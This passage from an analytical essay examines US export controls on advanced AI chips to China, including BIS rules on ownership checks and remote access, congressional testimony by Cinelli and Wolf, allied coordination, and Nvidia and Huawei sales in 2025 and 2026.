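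Officials can be deceived too, and if inspectors wrongly reassure the government, it has no warning to pass on. In another American case from March 2026, prosecutors allege that three men used false documents and set up dummy servers to mislead inspectors, according to *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a Justice Department announcement carried by MCAC on a Maryland government page.

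These cases cannot show how many chips reach China illegally, because prosecutors can charge only the schemes they find. But with $300 million at issue in one indictment, deliberate evasion is too large to leave out when explaining how chips get past the controls. Cinelli says little about it in her testimony.

### New duties to check ownership

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has done a little of what Cinelli asked for, though nothing suggests that her testimony was the reason. In *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), BIS said it was responding to public requests for more procedures for checking customers. The rule requires foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs, to presume that certain advanced chips belong under 3A090.a, the strictest chip category, unless they can show otherwise.

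BIS keeps a list of approved chip designers and packaging companies that it considers unlikely to divert chips, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators*. Through this list, the government shares which companies it trusts without revealing which others it suspects.

BIS shifted the work of identifying restricted buyers from itself to exporters with the affiliates rule, published on 30 September 2025. The rule extended the restrictions on companies on the Entity List and certain other lists to foreign companies that they owned by 50 per cent or more. This closed a gap that had let listed companies buy through subsidiaries BIS had not named.

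Paul, Weiss' *New Commerce Rule Applies Entity List and Other Restrictions* explains that an exporter who knew a foreign company had a listed owner now had an "affirmative duty" to determine what percentage that owner held. If the exporter could not do so, it had to get a licence unless an exception applied. BIS also told exporters to be more cautious when a listed party held a significant minority stake.

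BIS suspended the rule on 10 November 2025, about six weeks after publishing it. The suspension was due to last a year, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended it until 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026) linked the extension to the US-China trade truce. The suspension is therefore poor evidence of whether exporters could have carried out the checks.

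If A and B in the earlier example were on the Entity List instead of the Treasury's list, their stakes would not have brought the buyer under their restrictions before the affiliates rule. The rule changed that for six weeks in the autumn of 2025. It has not applied since, but it will again in January 2027 unless BIS acts. A company that built a system for tracing ownership has to decide whether to keep paying for it.

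### Remote access and the five countries

The November 2026 rule dealt with a practice that BIS had treated as lawful. BIS advised in January 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to the EAR, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore rent time on chips in a Malaysian data centre even if it could not have imported them without a licence.

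The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), which uses the government's new term for AI, says the rule will keep companies from "circumventing" existing restrictions through remote computing. Wessel might have called such rentals gaming, while Cinelli might have called them using the system's flexibility. The choice of word can have legal consequences. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) warns that the rule makes "contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data-centre arrangements. Companies that relied on the old advice may now have to defend those arrangements.

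An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that the data centre receiving the chips will serve companies from China, Macau or another D:5 country on a large scale. Under the EAR, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability. BIS set the threshold at a combined processing performance of 12 million, using the same measure as the chip thresholds. With chips that score 4,992 each, like the A800, a data centre would cross it at

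12,000,000 ÷ 4,992 ≈ 2,404 chips.

Data centres that operate as a single unit count as one. An operator that begins such a service after receiving the chips also needs a licence, and those already providing the service have 90 days to get one. BIS exempted the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use.

The number is clear, and companies can plan around it, as Nvidia did with the A800. On the day the rule took effect, Morrison Foerster advised operators with several sites to consider keeping the computing they provide to customers from D:5 countries and Macau separate from the rest of their business.

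The Bureau of Industry and Security also requires data centres, foreign foundries and chip exporters to check whether persons in those places directly or indirectly own or control their customers. These companies must now answer, more often and in more detail, the question that Cinelli said exporters frequently cannot answer.

BIS judged the risk of diversion to be higher than normal in five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, so the rule requires a licence for every buyer there except qualifying American-owned companies. This relies less on what the seller can discover, because officials can compare an application with intelligence that they would not give the exporter. It deals with Cinelli's information gap without publishing anything, but legitimate buyers in the five countries now have to wait for licences too. Smugglers may also move to other countries, which is presumably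 why the rule lets the Commerce Secretary add to the list.

The exemption may leave its own gap. A week after the rule took effect, Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) reported on a CBS News investigation into companies in the United States with Chinese owners, some of which had leased or sold advanced chips to firms in Southeast Asia. A purchase inside the United States is not normally an export, so such a company can often acquire chips without a licence. If a company headquartered in China owns it, the older licence requirement applies when it ships the chips abroad. But the exemption depends on where a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, and a company owned by individuals may have no foreign parent. It could therefore appear to qualify when it sends chips to its own data centre in Malaysia.

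## Effectiveness and whether unilateral controls hold

Stopping smugglers would not be enough to make the chip controls effective, because China could still make its own chips or buy equipment from countries that don't restrict it. "Effective" can mean that a control stops particular sales, that it slows China's progress in chips and AI, or that it does so at a cost the United States is willing to accept. Cinelli's evidence is mostly about cost, and the only costs it covers are those to exporters. She also explains why a control might miss some sales, such as wrong codes and hidden owners. She predicts how the controls will affect China's progress but doesn't measure whether they have slowed it.

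Cinelli predicts that a purely reactive system will always be behind. She also told the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission that such a system "will be ineffective" unless officials define technologies like AI more precisely. She said this while discussing the planned limits on American investment in China, so it is not a finding about the chip rules. When Commissioner Glas asked her to grade effectiveness and enforcement, she spoke only about enforcement.

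The government had no good measure of whether the controls worked either. Kevin Wolf said BIS lacked the resources to evaluate most of its controls properly. He wanted Congress to fund a Commerce Department office that would study whether foreign substitutes exist, whether a control keeps an item from its target, and what the control costs American industry. Licensing statistics can't answer these questions. Companies rarely apply for licences they expect BIS to refuse, so approval rates stay high even when a control deters many sales.

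### Why Washington acted mostly alone in 2022

In *Measures to Limit the Flow of Key Technologies to China*, her written statement for the hearing, Cinelli (2024) says US officials discussed the first chip rule in advance with Japan, the Netherlands and the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence partnership (the UK, Australia, Canada and New Zealand). Japan and the Netherlands mattered most because their companies make machines that advanced chip plants need. US officials believed joint controls would work better, but the two countries were "at different stages" in developing their export policies. BIS went ahead with a mostly unilateral rule, and Cinelli doesn't say it should have waited.

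Cinelli says Japan and the Netherlands imposed their own restrictions in "mid-2024". That can't be right, because she testified in May 2024 and places their decision before the US rule of October 2023. Both countries acted in 2023. Wolf's testimony links to the official texts, a Japanese ministerial ordinance of 23 May and a regulation in the Dutch government gazette. The Japanese controls took effect that July and the Dutch controls in September.

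The correction matters because it shortens the time that Washington acted alone. Japan issued its ordinance seven and a half months after the first US rule, and by Wolf's account the October 2023 revisions brought the US list of controlled tools mostly into line with the Japanese and Dutch lists. The allies still followed after Washington acted first, and the US rule may have pushed them to do so, although the earlier talks make it hard to tell how much it contributed.

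### What it takes to persuade allies

Cinelli told the Commission that persuasion works only if governments share an understanding of the problem, and she doubted that Washington had done enough to create one. Allies do not all receive the same military and intelligence information, so they may see China differently. She thought AUKUS had gone better because Australia and the UK already shared intelligence with the United States and then received more detailed information, which helped offset the economic arguments against cooperation.

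Wolf's experience abroad suggests that information will not always be enough. Some of the people he met understood the US case but stayed quiet because controls on American companies helped their own. Others said no ally would accept the full range of US controls because the Chinese market is so large. Allies are also more exposed to Chinese retaliation. Wolf therefore raised the idea of economic rewards, such as lower tariffs or agreements on critical minerals, for countries that adopt matching controls, though he admitted that most of these ideas were probably bad.

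Law is another obstacle. Cinelli mentioned differences between legal systems, and Wolf said allies generally had no legal authority to restrict exports to companies on the US Entity List, even if they wanted to.

Cinelli also warned that fully blacklisting Chinese companies could provoke the "ire" of allies while Washington was trying to coordinate with them. The AI Diffusion Rule later drew a similar reaction, though it set licensing terms for whole countries instead of blacklisting companies. According to Morrison Foerster, the government abandoned the rule amid protests from industry and US partners and allies.

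### Her 2021 warning about delay

In September 2021 Cinelli had been more worried about waiting for other countries. In *Assessing Export Controls and Foreign Investment Review*, she told the Commission that international negotiations over control lists take time, and that technology can move almost without limit while they continue. She gave the example of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that coordinate controls on arms and dual-use goods. Its members agreed in December 2019 to control six emerging technologies, but the Commerce Department did not add them to its own list until October 2020, almost ten months later.

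The example is weaker evidence of diplomatic delay than it looks, because those ten months began after the negotiations had ended. They measure how slowly Washington carried out an existing agreement, which it could have done faster without persuading anyone. Cinelli's main concern about the gap was with foreign investment reviews rather than exports, since the six technologies did not count as "critical technologies" in those reviews until they were on the US list. Wolf gave better evidence of diplomatic delay, noting that Wassenaar works by consensus and that Russia, a member, had been blocking new controls.

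Her two testimonies are in tension, because waiting for allies leaves technology uncontrolled, while acting quickly and alone produces the kind of rule she criticised in 2024. In 2021 she discussed one existing tool that might help, a temporary classification called 0Y521. The Commerce Department created it in 2012 for items that deserve control but are not yet on the list. By her account, it lasts one year, and the department can extend it for another. She noted that the public knew little about how it worked and asked how many items had gone into the category and where they had ended up.

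A temporary code, 0Y521, would let BIS stop American exports while diplomats negotiate, but as a unilateral control it would not restrict foreign suppliers. BIS also didn't need the code to act quickly in 2022, because its interim final rule took effect almost immediately. 0Y521 would have added an expiry date, which would have forced officials to decide whether to keep the control. Similarly, a unilateral control under Section 1758 must become multilateral within three years unless there is a good reason to keep it unilateral. BIS avoided that deadline in 2022 by not using Section 1758.

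Anticipatory rules would give diplomats more time before China acquires a technology, but would also make their job harder. If allies must first agree on what the problem is, as Cinelli says, they will be hardest to convince before any harm has appeared.

Some governments have partly avoided the delay. In what officials call "Wassenaar minus one", like-minded members adopt controls at home that they would have agreed as a group if Russia had not objected. By the spring of 2024, the UK, France, Spain and Japan had done this for items including quantum computers and chipmaking equipment. Wolf called this excellent progress, but the national lists do not match exactly, so a company that exports from several countries has to follow several versions. This adds to the compliance costs that Cinelli complains about.

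### "Run faster" and the missing investment

In her 2021 testimony, Cinelli says officials in the 1990s based policy on the belief that the United States could safely export some of its technology because American industry would stay several generations ahead. But she says government research budgets then fell, and companies moved their research away from the areas that mattered most for national security.

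Cinelli gives figures on classification but not on budgets, so her numbers can't show that the United States invested too little. Of the rulings that the State Department published between 2010 and 2020, about 84 per cent placed the item under Commerce Department control. About 26 per cent of those items, or roughly 22 per cent of all the rulings, were EAR99, the least restricted category.

The complaint about investment was already partly out of date for chips by 2024. Peter Harrell told the Commission that much of the manufacturing money in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 had come through, although the research money lagged. He estimated that American technology and venture capital companies were investing $100 billion to $300 billion a year in AI.

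Harrell recalled that Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had changed the aim of US policy from staying a couple of generations ahead of China in chips to staying as far ahead as possible. The October 2022 rule in effect returned to "deny and delay". The January 2026 decision to allow sales of the H200 to China moved partly back towards "run faster", because the H200 belongs to Nvidia's Hopper generation and Nvidia was already selling its newer Blackwell chips elsewhere.

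### Wolf's theory of fading effect

Wolf explained more explicitly when controls work. In his view, a unilateral control almost always works at first, because American companies dominate the industries concerned. Foreign suppliers then see a chance to sell something the control doesn't cover. Even the foreign direct product rules weaken over time, as manufacturers remove American parts, software and tools from their production. A control lasts longer when all the main producer countries adopt it, because the buyer can't turn to another supplier.

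Wolf's example of a weak control was the limit on US persons, because when an American engineer stops servicing machines at a Chinese plant, a foreign competitor can send its own. No other country had copied that limit, the US controls on ordinary goods going to such plants, or the US controls on exports to Entity List companies. Wolf thought all three were quickly losing their effect. He expected much more from the controls on chipmaking tools that Japan and the Netherlands had matched. He also thought the foreign direct product rules were working well, since every chip in the world is made partly with equipment derived from US technology.

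Wolf said he was reporting "anecdotes and impressions". His theory is also difficult to disprove. He told Glas that a control might lose its effect in 20 years or two days, depending on the technology, so if one still works after five years, he can say it is fading slowly.

Harrell's account of Huawei fits the pattern of controls fading over time. He said US restrictions slowed the company for "a couple of years", but by 2024 it had adapted and was expanding abroad again. He concluded that Washington should put more pressure on Huawei, while Wolf's main answer to fading controls was to bring in allies.

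### Nvidia's sales to China in 2025 and 2026

Sales of Nvidia chips since then are a poor test of either witness's account, because both governments kept changing what they allowed. In April 2025 the Trump administration halted exports of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China to meet US limits, then reversed the decision three months later, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. The H200 decision followed. These changes went well beyond correcting the text of a rule, so Wolf's description of US aims as stable, which he had good grounds for in 2024, no longer holds for AI chips.

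Permission to sell the H200 did not immediately lead to many sales. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, as Quaggin (2026) reported in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*. Reluctance at the top of BIS does not seem to have been the reason, since Kessler had pressed his staff to approve the sales faster, according to three people quoted in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

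Beijing was also restricting H200 chips. In August, James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that China had begun to admit limited numbers for ByteDance and Tencent. Each company's US licence was understood to cover up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland.

Sales then rose sharply, but Nvidia stopped shipping soon afterwards. The company sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in its third quarter, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). That would be about 80,000 chips at an assumed price of $30,000 each. On 17 November, Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company's forecast included no more of these sales.

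For much of 2026, Chinese import policy probably kept out more H200s than US export controls did. Attributing the whole fall in Nvidia's Chinese business to the controls therefore overstates both their effect and the revenue they cost Nvidia.

Chinese companies can also remotely use chips in other countries, so imports don't fully measure their computing power. This access is becoming more restricted too. About 760 H200s in one data centre would reach the threshold in the November 2026 rule on remote access, far fewer than the 100,000 that each company's licence reportedly covered.

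### Huawei's output and what it shows

Chinese chipmakers have taken over much of the market that Nvidia lost. In June 2026, *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reported that the two companies were set to dominate AI server chip sales in China. Analysts cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* expect domestic chips to displace nearly all foreign ones. Eric Xu, one of Huawei's leaders, said in the autumn that its Ascend chips already outsold Nvidia's in China, according to the Russian site ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026), though this was Huawei's own estimate.

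These figures are the best evidence that the controls are losing their effect, but market share can rise while total computing power falls. Suppose Chinese buyers get 100 units of computing power a year, 60 from Nvidia and 40 from domestic companies. If Nvidia's sales fall to 5 and domestic output grows to 45, the domestic share is

45 ÷ 50 = 90 per cent,

up from 40 per cent, yet buyers have half as much new computing power as before. The numbers are invented, but they show why a 90 per cent share would not prove that China had made up for the chips it lost.

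The best evidence that the controls still slow China is that Huawei cannot make enough chips. Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, reported in September that the company had brought forward the training version of its Ascend 960 by nine months but admitted that supply could not keep up with demand. The 960 is due to go on sale in 2027, and Huawei's chips still trail Nvidia's best, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). Huawei is trying to narrow the gap by linking many processors and making its own memory.

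If the controls on chipmaking tools were working, Wolf's theory would predict a shortage of chips. China can design a replacement for an Nvidia chip more easily than it can replace the machines that make it. In 2019 the Dutch government withheld the licence ASML needed to ship an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine to China, and no other company sold such machines. But allied controls may not have caused the shortage, because demand for AI chips has grown very quickly and even a company with unrestricted access to tools could run short.

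Wolf was partly wrong to expect competitors from third countries to replace American suppliers, because the replacements for AI chips came from China. The foreign direct product rules helped keep other countries' chipmakers out of the Chinese market, and Beijing's limits on imports protected Chinese companies from competition. Matching controls by other countries would therefore add less on finished chips than on the machines, parts and servicing that Chinese chip plants still need from abroad.

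Southeast Asia may provide a clearer test of his theory. The Straits Times lists Malaysia among the markets that Huawei is exploring, and under the November 2026 rule, companies there have a reason to consider Ascend chips if they do not want to wait for a US licence. But Huawei will have few chips to sell them until it can meet demand at home.
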